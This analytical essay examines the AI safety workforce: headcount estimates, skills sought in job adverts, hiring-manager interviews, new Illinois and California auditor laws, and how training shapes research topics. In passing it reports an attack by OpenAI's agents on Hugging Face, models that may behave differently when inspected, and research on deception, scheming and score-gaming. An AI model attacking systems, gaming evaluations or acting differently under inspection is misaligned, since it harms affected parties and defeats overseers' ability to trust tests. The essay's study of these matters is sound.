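If the trial traced 356 people in each group and found identical results, it would still rule out an effect of more than about seven percentage points in either direction, which should discourage anyone from rewriting a syllabus to fill assurance jobs. It would not rule out an effect as small as the one at St Gallen. Detecting a rise of 2.7 points from 30% would take about 4,600 people in each group.

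## Which skills the field has and which employers seek

A university that rewrites its syllabus to fill assurance jobs assumes that employers can't already fill them. The usual argument is that AI safety attracts plenty of researchers but very few people who can inspect a finished system and vouch for it. That may be true, but the available figures come from lists that omit most people with those skills.

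### Who is already in the field

A count from September 2025 found the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, mainly governance, policy research and advocacy. The same author's earlier estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. On those figures, non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half in three years and accounted for more than half of the added staff.

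The count puts each organisation in one category and estimates its headcount. It has no category for assurance. Three evaluation bodies (AISI, METR and Apollo Research) have 100 of the 620 technical posts. Only one group, AI Standards Labs, works on standards, and it has 2 of the 489 non-technical posts.

Some of the numbers are clearly wrong. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The author also guessed how many people at each non-technical organisation work on AI safety. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, is listed with 25, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. AISI's total of 75 staff across the two tables may be too low, since one job board carried 215 of its adverts in the three years to March 2026. Some of those adverts were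 probably repeats or sought replacements for people who had left.

The count puts each organisation in one category, which can hide other work its staff do. All 40 of Anthropic's staff in the count come under interpretability, even if some of them do evaluation or other alignment research. All ten people at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation come under governance, although the centre's name suggests that some may work on standards. The two people at AI Standards Labs are therefore a minimum for standards work, even among the organisations in the count.

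The biggest omission from these tables is everyone outside organisations known for AI safety. Engineers who check the vision system in a train, or review the evidence for a diagnostic model at a device maker, also do AI assurance. The table below shows the effect of adding 500 such engineers. That number is hypothetical, but it amounts to only about 14 at each of the 35 organisations that partner with York's doctoral centre.

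| Who counts as the field | Total people | In assurance or standards |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the count | 1,109 | 2 (0.2%) |
| The same organisations, treating evaluation as assurance | 1,109 | 102 (9%) |
| The same organisations plus 500 assurance engineers in other industries | 1,609 | 502 (31%) |

The right row depends on the job. The train engineer could probably write the hospital's safety case after learning how the ward works, but she probably couldn't design a test for whether a model deceives its supervisors. For designing such tests, the narrower count is more accurate, although it also misses university researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety.

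### What the adverts ask for

The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours runs the job board that carried AISI's adverts. An analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the board, from March 2023 to March 2026, counted how many the board's staff had tagged with each skill. A posting can have several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100. "AI companies" here means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which had 645 postings between them.

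| Skill | All postings | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% |

AI companies most often required skills in information security, which means protecting models and other systems from theft and intrusion. Neither of the two hospital assignments would prepare a student for this work. The usual picture of AI companies as places where agent-centric graduates go to do alignment research leaves it out, which is a serious omission.

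The research figure also covers more than alignment. Of the 1,571 postings that asked for research, 414 also asked for policy, and many of those were presumably for people who study regulation. Excluding those 414 lowers research from 43% of postings to 32%, which still includes both alignment researchers and evaluators.

Public institutions also differ in the skills they seek. AISI asked for research skills in 54% of its postings and policy skills in 39%. Other public institutions asked for policy skills in about 75% of their 171 postings and research skills in about 40%. A graduate who wants a government job but has trained only to run experiments therefore has one very good prospect, AISI, and few others.

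The data can't show how much demand there is for assurance or standards, because the board has no tag for either. An advert for someone to review safety cases could come under research, policy or "other", and "other" covers only 5% of postings. Many such adverts would never appear on the board. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that the board aims to list only jobs that can contribute to a career reducing the largest risks from AI. This would exclude a job assuring train brakes, even if employers struggled to fill it.

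According to the same article, the board should not be read as a neutral record of the market. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may well have wanted more policy staff that year, but the people choosing the adverts had also become keener on policy.

### What hiring managers told MATS

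Interviews can reveal why employers turn people down, which job adverts don't show. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and safety start-ups.

Their main complaint was a lack of senior people who can supervise others. An organisation might have the money for five junior researchers, but if its only senior researcher can properly supervise two, hiring all five would make everyone's work worse. Organisations therefore wait for people who need very little supervision. A few large ones had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on how many people they could hire.

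A bad hire takes up a lot of a senior person's time, so managers rely on people they trust. The best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, and the next best is a recommendation from a respected colleague who has. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one person complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS alumni mentioned a mentor's reference as a benefit less often than the skills they had learned, but the reference may have helped them more in getting hired.

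MATS Research sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established research agenda, Connectors come up with new agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and help other people's research get done and used. In the hospital example, an Iterator would run fifty variations of the missing-potassium test by the end of the month. A Connector might find a new way to distinguish a model that is gaming its score from one that is bad at arithmetic. An Amplifier would get the hospital, the vendor and the researchers to agree on access to the records.

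Employers currently want mostly Iterators, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years. They also found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code that someone later has to rewrite. If the organisations are right, a student who spends a course learning to run standard experiments is learning the part of the job likely to change first.

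AI companies also treat researching a safety method and building it into a product as separate jobs. The product job means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and companies usually give it to engineers they already employ. An outsider with specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, has a better chance at the research job.

In governance, the field lacked people with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people learn this mostly through internships and mentors. They also wanted candidates who can explain technical matters to non-experts, work with people they disagree with and accept partial wins.

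None of the three types of researcher is tied to a single framing. A safety-engineering graduate could be an excellent Amplifier, and an agent-centric graduate who needs constant direction would make a poor Iterator. The managers mostly described people by how much they could do unaided, which fits the view that employers do much of the sorting. Two of their suggestions for training programmes also fit this view, because they would help employers choose people without necessarily teaching those people anything. Some managers wanted longer observation, because a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

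The interviews have limits. MATS runs a fellowship, so it benefits from the finding that fellowships are an important route to a job. It chose the organisations and published a summary of impressions without saying how many interviewees held each view. It spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work, and the summary doesn't mention safety cases or certification. The forecasts about Connectors are also hard to rely on because MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was.

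### New laws that need auditors

If the adverts and interviews hardly mention assurance, that may be because few people had to buy it from outside before 2026. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires the largest developers to have an independent auditor check each year, starting in 2028, whether they are following their own safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. This requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, which is probably only a handful today.

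Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the frontier AI laws in California and New York and with parts of the EU's AI Act. These laws mostly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. This also creates work, but developers can give it to their own staff.

California has since set up a system for the auditors themselves. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law creating a registry of AI auditors and another creating a higher tier of "independent verification organisations". Nine days later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought several deadlines forward. In November, a panel of experts recommended going much further. The table shows the position after those recommendations.

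| Source of work | Who would have to use it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audits | The largest AI developers | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California auditor registry | Anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws | Law, with the registry due by 1 December 2027 and registration compulsory from 2029 |
| California's verification organisations | Nobody, since companies can choose whether to hire one | Law, with criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
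| California child-safety audits | Operators of companion chatbots | Law, signed in September 2026 |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | AI companies in California | Recommendation |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary commitments |

The registry is a smaller source of jobs than it sounds. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires any company to get an audit. An audit may help a company that is sued over harm from its model, since it is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. It is unclear how many companies will pay for one.

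The recommendations would create far more work. They include compulsory independent testing at every stage of a model's life and shutdown procedures verified by someone outside the company, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But they need legislation, which can be introduced from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the one to sign it.

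Even the Illinois law may not need many people. If it covers six companies and each audit occupies 15 people all year, that makes 90 jobs, slightly fewer than the count for the three evaluation bodies. This would be a large increase in independent assurance of frontier models, but still a small number of jobs for a university deciding how many students to admit. Child-safety audits could add more, because many more companies run chatbots than train frontier models. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes these audits as one of several new protections for minors who use companion chatbots.

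An Illinois auditor has to judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims, which is similar to reviewing a safety case. The framework being audited must also cover catastrophic risks, outside evaluations and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An audit team therefore needs expertise in both model testing and information security, the skill that AI companies already advertise for most.

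California's two tiers divide the skills in a similar way. To register, an auditor must list its certifications and describe its procedures, with reference to published standards. To qualify for the higher tier, it must show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. An accountancy firm could probably meet the first set of requirements easily, while METR or Apollo would find the second easier.

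Evaluators embedded in AI companies would need skills closer to those taught in the agent-centric hospital class. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's decision to give independent evaluators employee-like access. With that access, evaluators could watch a model during training and run their own tests rather than rely on results the company chose to send them. Two companies won't create work for many evaluators, but California's executive order also sought advice on requiring such arrangements at all large frontier developers.

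Independence from AI companies may turn out to be as scarce as any technical skill. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that METR's Rif Saurous said at a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The November panel suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer pick their own auditors.

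Some critics think the laws have come too early. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Trade groups have their own reasons to oppose audits, but they have a point. Without a national standard, an auditor can still check whether a company kept to its framework, but judging whether the framework was good enough is much harder. If legislators want auditors to make that judgment, the field may need people who can write standards before it needs many more auditors.

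Europe also has this kind of demand, but its size is unclear. The adverts from the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory show little more than that such jobs exist.

### Whether there are too many researchers

The analysis of job postings concluded that training programmes seem to concentrate too heavily on research. The best evidence may be that, of 349 adverts for leadership posts, 52% listed management skills and only 9% listed research, although some of these posts surely require technical knowledge that the tags don't record. The high demand for information security at AI companies also supports this conclusion.

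But there is little sign of a glut of researchers in the raw numbers. The board carried about 520 postings a year that asked for research skills, while MATS's eighth programme had 98 people and ARENA's two rounds in 2026 had 55. Those two programmes are only part of the supply, but even if they doubled in size, they would produce fewer people than there are research postings.

However, only 6% of the jobs in the June 2026 snapshot of eight AI safety organisations were clearly open to people early in their careers. If the same were true of the 520 research postings, about 31 a year would be open to them. Those two programmes alone would supply several applicants for each, and candidates from the ordinary job market would compete too. So the field may have too many new researchers for its junior jobs and still lack enough experienced researchers to fill the other jobs.

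Changing the framing of courses wouldn't fix that. If half of next year's alignment students learned hazard analysis instead, they would still be beginners, and nobody has shown that assurance employers have more openings for beginners. Even rough figures for applicants per vacancy, split by type of work and years of experience, would be more useful than another count of job adverts. AISI and Anthropic must have these figures for their own jobs.

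### Whether the real shortage is of senior people

The MATS interviews support a simpler explanation, that technical teams are short of people who can work alone and supervise others. This shortage limits how many juniors the field can take on. For example, if 100 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, and each junior needs three years of supervision, the field has room for 300 juniors at once and takes on about 100 new ones a year. Training 200 people a year instead of 100 would not add places until some of the juniors became supervisors.

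The job board figures that 80,000 Hours published in early 2025 are compatible with the June 2026 snapshot, and both are discouraging for recent graduates. Most AI jobs on the board were for people with one to nine years of experience, and relatively few were for senior people. But 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, and such jobs may never be advertised publicly. Its "junior" category also runs from one to four years, which would exclude someone straight out of a course, while the snapshot used a lower cut-off of two years.

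It is less clear that the shortage covers every specialty. The evidence is reasonably good for technical research, although it comes from employers who would presumably always like more senior applicants. In governance, managers said they lacked people with government experience, which a person can get in a few years as a junior official. Someone who has spent 20 years in a ministry may be very senior and still know little about AI. The interviews provide no evidence either way about assurance.

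Assurance could easily be different, because it already has many senior people, who work on aircraft, trains and medical devices. It is unclear whether their experience with those systems would be useful to an AI auditor.

### Recruiting assurance staff from other industries

Legislators in Illinois assumed that existing firms could supply the auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, told CBS News that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. California went further with a law under which licensed accountants in good standing automatically meet some of the requirements on independence and reporting.

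Some skills from other professions clearly transfer. Accountants know how to sample records, stay independent of a client and sign their conclusions. Safety engineers know how to notice when a well-written argument omits a hazard. Someone who has spent years asking whether a pharmacist really reads the orders she approves would probably ask good questions about the staff who monitor an AI company's agents.

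Auditing skills from other industries don't include knowing when a language model's test results mean little. Unlike a brake, a language model may behave differently when it is being inspected. A railway auditor might therefore accept a clean set of results that a good evaluator would immediately distrust. A mixed team makes sense, but someone on it has to understand both kinds of evidence well enough to notice when they conflict.

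AI companies are another possible source of auditors, but California's law temporarily restricts which audits their former employees can work on. An auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. A safety researcher who leaves Anthropic could start auditing OpenAI immediately but would have to wait a year before auditing her own former work. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the rule will affect a good share of the most knowledgeable people.

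Recruiters may also be overlooking safety engineers. In a newsletter on which skills carry over to AI safety, 80,000 Hours covers marketing, journalism, operations, event planning, government, community building and academic research, but not safety engineering, auditing or certification. These are only examples, and the newsletter's general advice, that people with a useful skill can learn about AI later, applies to safety engineers at least as well as to event planners. But a safety engineer who read it would have no particular reason to think that employers were looking for people with her skills.

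For the audits, recruiting people with experience of safety cases looks more promising than training beginners. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, about when the first full-time students at York's doctoral centre finish. Someone who has worked on safety cases for ten years could learn the basics of model evaluation well before then. BlueDot's 30-hour technical course would probably teach her which results to question, though it wouldn't make her an evaluator. Retraining an evaluator in safety engineering seems slower, since an evaluator can learn to draw a control structure in a week but would need longer to learn what usually goes wrong when a hospital changes its shifts.

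California's registry should provide some evidence on this. Once it opens, auditors will have to file their certifications and a description of their services, and the state will publish information about them. If most early entries are accountancy and engineering firms, other industries are filling the gap, whereas a majority of organisations like METR would mean that people trained to evaluate models have moved into assurance without a safety-engineering course. The registry will list firms rather than their staff, so someone would still have to ask individual auditors what they did before.

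## Whether the people trained shape what gets researched

A railway engineer who retrains as an AI auditor will probably keep asking the questions a railway engineer asks. If several hundred people did the same, AI safety researchers might start to study different problems. Some critics think that people who worry about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) have already changed the field in this way. If so, a course could matter even if all its students would have entered the field anyway, because it would influence what they, and later their own students, choose to study.

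### From newcomer to mentor

The effect would build up slowly. A newcomer learns a method, such as testing whether a model games its score, and extends it in her first papers because it is what she does best. A few years later she mentors newcomers, reviews papers and helps decide whom to hire. She finds work like her own easiest to judge, so she tends to favour people who learned the same method. Those people later do the same, so the method can stay popular without anyone intending it.

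Favouritism alone wouldn't keep one method dominant for long, though. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 mentors study deceptive models and 20 study hospital systems, and three times out of four, each mentor picks a successor who studies the same subject. The next generation would split 65 to 35, and the one after that about 58 to 42. The majority lasts only if mentors are much pickier than this, or if hardly anyone who studies hospitals applies. Courses could affect who applies, since they supply many of the applicants.

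Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, arguing that people interested in existential risk, the long-term future and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) have formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the group's ideas into wider debates. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on their work, this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

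The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career because of it and ends up building language models at a technology company. But the study analyses the community's practices and doesn't trace real students from a course to their later research. It also describes training as only one part of a loop in which money plays a large role, including the grants that the FTX Future Fund made in 2022.

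*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a related argument about disciplines in response to the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. Dobbe writes that computer scientists and software engineers dominate AI development, so they understandably approach safety with the tools of their own fields. He thinks this leads them to confuse a reliable model with a safe system. For example, weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, but flying can still be safe because pilots train for sudden changes. A very accurate facial recognition system, however, can help someone persecute a minority.

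In the hospital, researchers with this blind spot might build an agent that never invents a potassium value but still let it rely on three-day-old results. But Dobbe makes no claim about courses or recruitment, and his career only partly fits a strict version of the argument. His master's degree was in systems and control, which is close to the approach he now defends, but his doctorate was in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley.

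Some evidence suggests that newcomers change what senior researchers study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that demand for advisers pushed some academics who work on language processing to embrace mechanistic interpretability. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in a 2024 paper that the subject's attractions included free pizza, students who needed advisers and funders who needed grant recipients. Other academics complained that the trainees kept rediscovering existing methods, perhaps because they had learned the subject mainly from others in the same small community.

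### Agendas set from above

The opposing view is that courses teach whatever senior people have already decided to study. Funders often pay for both the training and the jobs that follow. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Much of the money behind MATS and ARENA comes from a small circle of donors with similar concerns, according to the same article. If those donors lost interest in interpretability, both the courses and the job openings would probably change within a year or two.

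Company managers have even more direct control over their staff. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its work on the subject, but many newcomers still want to work on it.

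Commercial incentives push in the same direction. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) considered how much each kind of safety research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, started as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Research on improving human feedback accounted for 39% of the 80 safety papers they found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

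Outside events can also make a topic grow or shrink faster than any course could. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links these changes to the arrival of large language models. Its 2020 percentages would fit a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, so they are an unreliable baseline. Even so, Toronto's alignment course still spent about half its time on idealised agents in 2024, and this kind of teaching hasn't kept the topic prominent in published papers. The decline may look steeper than it was, because researchers also publish on forums that such counts leave out.

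The two views are hard to separate completely because today's funders and managers were once newcomers. METR has hired people who previously worked for Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and some staff surely move in the other direction too. Timing can help tell the explanations apart. A change of topic within a year of a new model or grant programme is unlikely to come from the slow promotion of former students. If researchers kept working on a topic after its funders had moved on, that would be much better evidence of the former students' influence.

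### How evaluation grew

Evaluation is a good test case because it has grown quickly since 2023. METR began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. The project's staff were testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Apollo Research launched later that year, and Britain set up what is now AISI around the time of its AI safety summit in November.

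General alignment training came before most of this, since BlueDot's alignment course and MATS were both running in 2022. Dedicated teaching on evaluation seems to have come after the organisations. ARENA's participants found its evaluation exercises less polished than the earlier weeks, perhaps because the material was newer. Some of the people who teach evaluation also come from the organisations. For example, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo has spoken at ARENA and was on Harvard's schedule.

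Alignment courses came first, followed roughly by evaluation organisations and then courses on evaluation. The alignment courses could therefore have influenced the evaluation organisations, but METR is a poor example of this. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from companies developing frontier models. They knew those models well and didn't need an introductory course to get the idea of testing them.

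Apollo is a better example. MATS lists it among the start-ups its alumni co-founded, so at least one founder had been through the programme. Apollo then began hiring evaluators and providing speakers for other courses, which is how a former trainee could influence the next generation. It specialises in deception and scheming, which are central worries of an agent-centric course. The founder may have taken the problem from the alignment community and found a different way to work on it.

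This shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. Someone able to start a research organisation might well have done so without MATS, and a funder still had to support it. METR was already testing models and the British government was hiring evaluators, so model evaluation would almost certainly have grown without Apollo. It might have included fewer tests for deception and more for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Changing that mix would be a real influence on research, though a much smaller one than creating the subject.

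Government institutes can also bring in methods without waiting for graduates. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes research as a core function of these bodies, which both conduct and fund it. One of its examples is the work of the British institute, AISI, on safety cases, a standard tool of safety engineering. SAINTS, York's doctoral centre, had only just admitted its first students in 2024, so AISI evidently adopted the tool without them.

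### How MATS's tracks changed

MATS stands for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a name that describes its early rounds well. Applicants chose a mentor's stream, and most streams covered alignment topics such as interpretability, deception and agent foundations. By 2026 the programme also had tracks in policy and strategy and in technical governance, meaning technical work that supports rules for AI, such as ways to check that developers comply.

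The new tracks could reflect changing interests among applicants, but they seem more likely to have followed a broadening of the field that had already happened. MATS accepts only about one applicant in twenty, so it could have filled its places with alignment researchers many times over. Mentors are harder to find than applicants, and a programme can't offer a policy track until people who already work on policy agree to supervise it.

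The new tracks may still influence future research. A fellow who spends 12 weeks working out how to verify a company's claims about its computing power is more likely to propose a similar project later than one who spent them looking for deception. MATS could check this by publishing each past fellow's track and what they were working on three years later. It would be especially useful to know what the earliest governance fellows are doing now and whom they have chosen to mentor.

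### What counts of papers show

Several studies have tried to measure what AI safety researchers work on. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found 2,783 candidate papers by searching two large academic databases and then following citations from 11 influential papers. They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow setting. They then read the remaining 383 and grouped them by the risk each addressed.

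*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the newest detailed breakdown of research topics at AI companies. It used a language model to pick out the safety papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI and sort them into eight categories. A separate classification covers every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It also used a language model, which read only titles and abstracts.

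| Count | Safety papers | Where they came from | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, up to November 2023 | Mostly peer-reviewed work from any field | Noisy or unusual data, then lack of monitoring |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80, January 2022 to July 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Human feedback (39%), mechanistic interpretability (24%), robustness (13%), evaluations (11%) |
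| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178, January 2020 to March 2025 | Five AI companies, six American universities | At companies, alignment and testing |
| Conference classification | 2,328, from 2019 to mid-2026 | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Interpretability (28%), alignment training (20%) |

"Undesirable behavior" came last in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's ranking of eight risks. It includes the few papers on existential risk and work on agents that tamper with their own reward signal. Misaligned goals fell under "lack of control enforcement", which ranked fourth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues a long tradition of making technology safe.

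Their method leaves out a lot of work from both traditions. The rule against narrow applications would exclude a hazard analysis of one radiotherapy machine, and the focus on peer review excludes most forum posts and many reports from AI companies. The search also ended on the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, too early to include the later growth in evaluation work.

Strauss and colleagues come closest to measuring the divide between the two hospital assignments. After they adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, nine of 1,527 company papers on generative AI (0.6%) mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance in the title or abstract, compared with 1.5% of university papers. Keyword searches miss some relevant work, but the figures fit Dobbe's complaint that AI researchers study models more than the places where people use them. The universities' share was only slightly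 higher, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

The conference figures are evidence against the idea that training programmes determine what the whole field studies. MATS led more of the safety papers than any other organisation in the classification, but its 48 papers were only about 2% of the total. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to an AI safety organisation, programme or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. The true 2026 number is probably higher, because the search could miss acknowledgements deep in a paper. Even so, most of the growth in safety papers seems to have come from researchers outside the AI safety community.

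A small group can still influence a large one if its work is widely read. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, while university papers averaged 22. Paper counts also miss influence through other channels. Only 55 of the conference papers were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, although METR and AISI do a lot of this work. Evaluators often publish reports on particular models instead of conference papers, and those reports can affect whether a company releases a model.

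The counts disagree even about which research area was largest in 2020. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and related work make up more than half of that year's safety papers. In the conference classification, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Both studies had few early papers, and each had to use its own definition of safety research.

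### Why the counts can't identify a cause

Even a perfect count of papers would not show why their number rose. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, 3.7 times the previous figure, and attributes the demand to the growth of large language models. Hendrycks attributes the interest to Anthropic's leadership and grantmakers, while Saphra and Wiegreffe point to students in need of supervisors. Mechanistic interpretability was also a favourite subject among ARENA's participants. All of these probably contributed to the rise.

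Strauss and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for the companies' choice of topics. They inferred these explanations, which are both plausible, from the topics and the companies' history. Their data don't include who trained the researchers or why the researchers chose their subjects.

A single decision can also produce both the training and the papers. Suppose a funder decides in 2027 that evaluation is neglected and funds a 50-place course and 20 research jobs. Two years later, graduates of the course hold most of the jobs, and the number of papers on evaluation has doubled. If physicists would have taken the same jobs and written much the same papers without the course, then it mainly affected who did the research, even though it may appear to have changed the research agenda.

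To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what people studied before their training and what they would have studied without it. MATS could come closest to learning this, because it matches applicants to mentors using both sides' rankings. Some fellows must narrowly miss one mentor and be matched with another who works on a different topic. If those fellows were still studying the second mentor's topic five years later, and choosing newcomers who shared it, that would be strong evidence for the first two steps of the mechanism. To see whether the mechanism changes the field as a whole, researchers would also have to check that the newcomers hadn't displaced other people who would have done the same research.

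Google DeepMind's retreat from some interpretability work offers a rougher test. Training still influences what gets researched if people trained in interpretability leave to continue it elsewhere or persuade their managers to bring it back, but not if most of them quietly move to whatever the company now wants.

### Automated research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, suggests that some research may not need the steady supply of new people assumed so far. AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures with little loss of general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the systems hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

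Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and did worse than the automated researchers. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans had only one attempt and the paper compares their methods with the best automated ones. More surprisingly, the automated researchers did no better when they started from human ideas. If that holds up, a senior researcher's advice on how to solve this kind of problem may soon be of little use.

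Her choice of problem would still matter a lot. The experiment covered failures that public benchmarks could already measure, so people had decided beforehand what counted as a failure and how to score it. Junior researchers have influence by extending the methods they were taught. This kind of automation would weaken that influence, because a machine could extend those methods faster. More influence would pass to the people who write benchmarks and those who control the computing budget.

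People will also have to judge whether the results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Automated research could therefore look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Researchers now learn to spot such errors partly by running routine experiments and getting them wrong. If companies stop hiring beginners to do that work, the people who can judge the results will increasingly be those who trained before automation, and their assumptions could last longer.

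Automated research could also help outsiders. A pharmacist who suspects that medication agents behave worse at night might be able to test the idea without joining a laboratory or persuading a mentor. But she would need a way to measure the problem, and a model's answers are much easier to score than how carefully tired staff read them. Automated researchers may therefore shift the field further towards the agent-centric assignment, whatever its courses teach.

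Writing a good benchmark may become one of the easier ways for a newcomer to influence research. For example, two physicians wrote the tasks in MedAgentBench, so an automated researcher told to raise scores on it would be working from their idea of what matters on a hospital ward.
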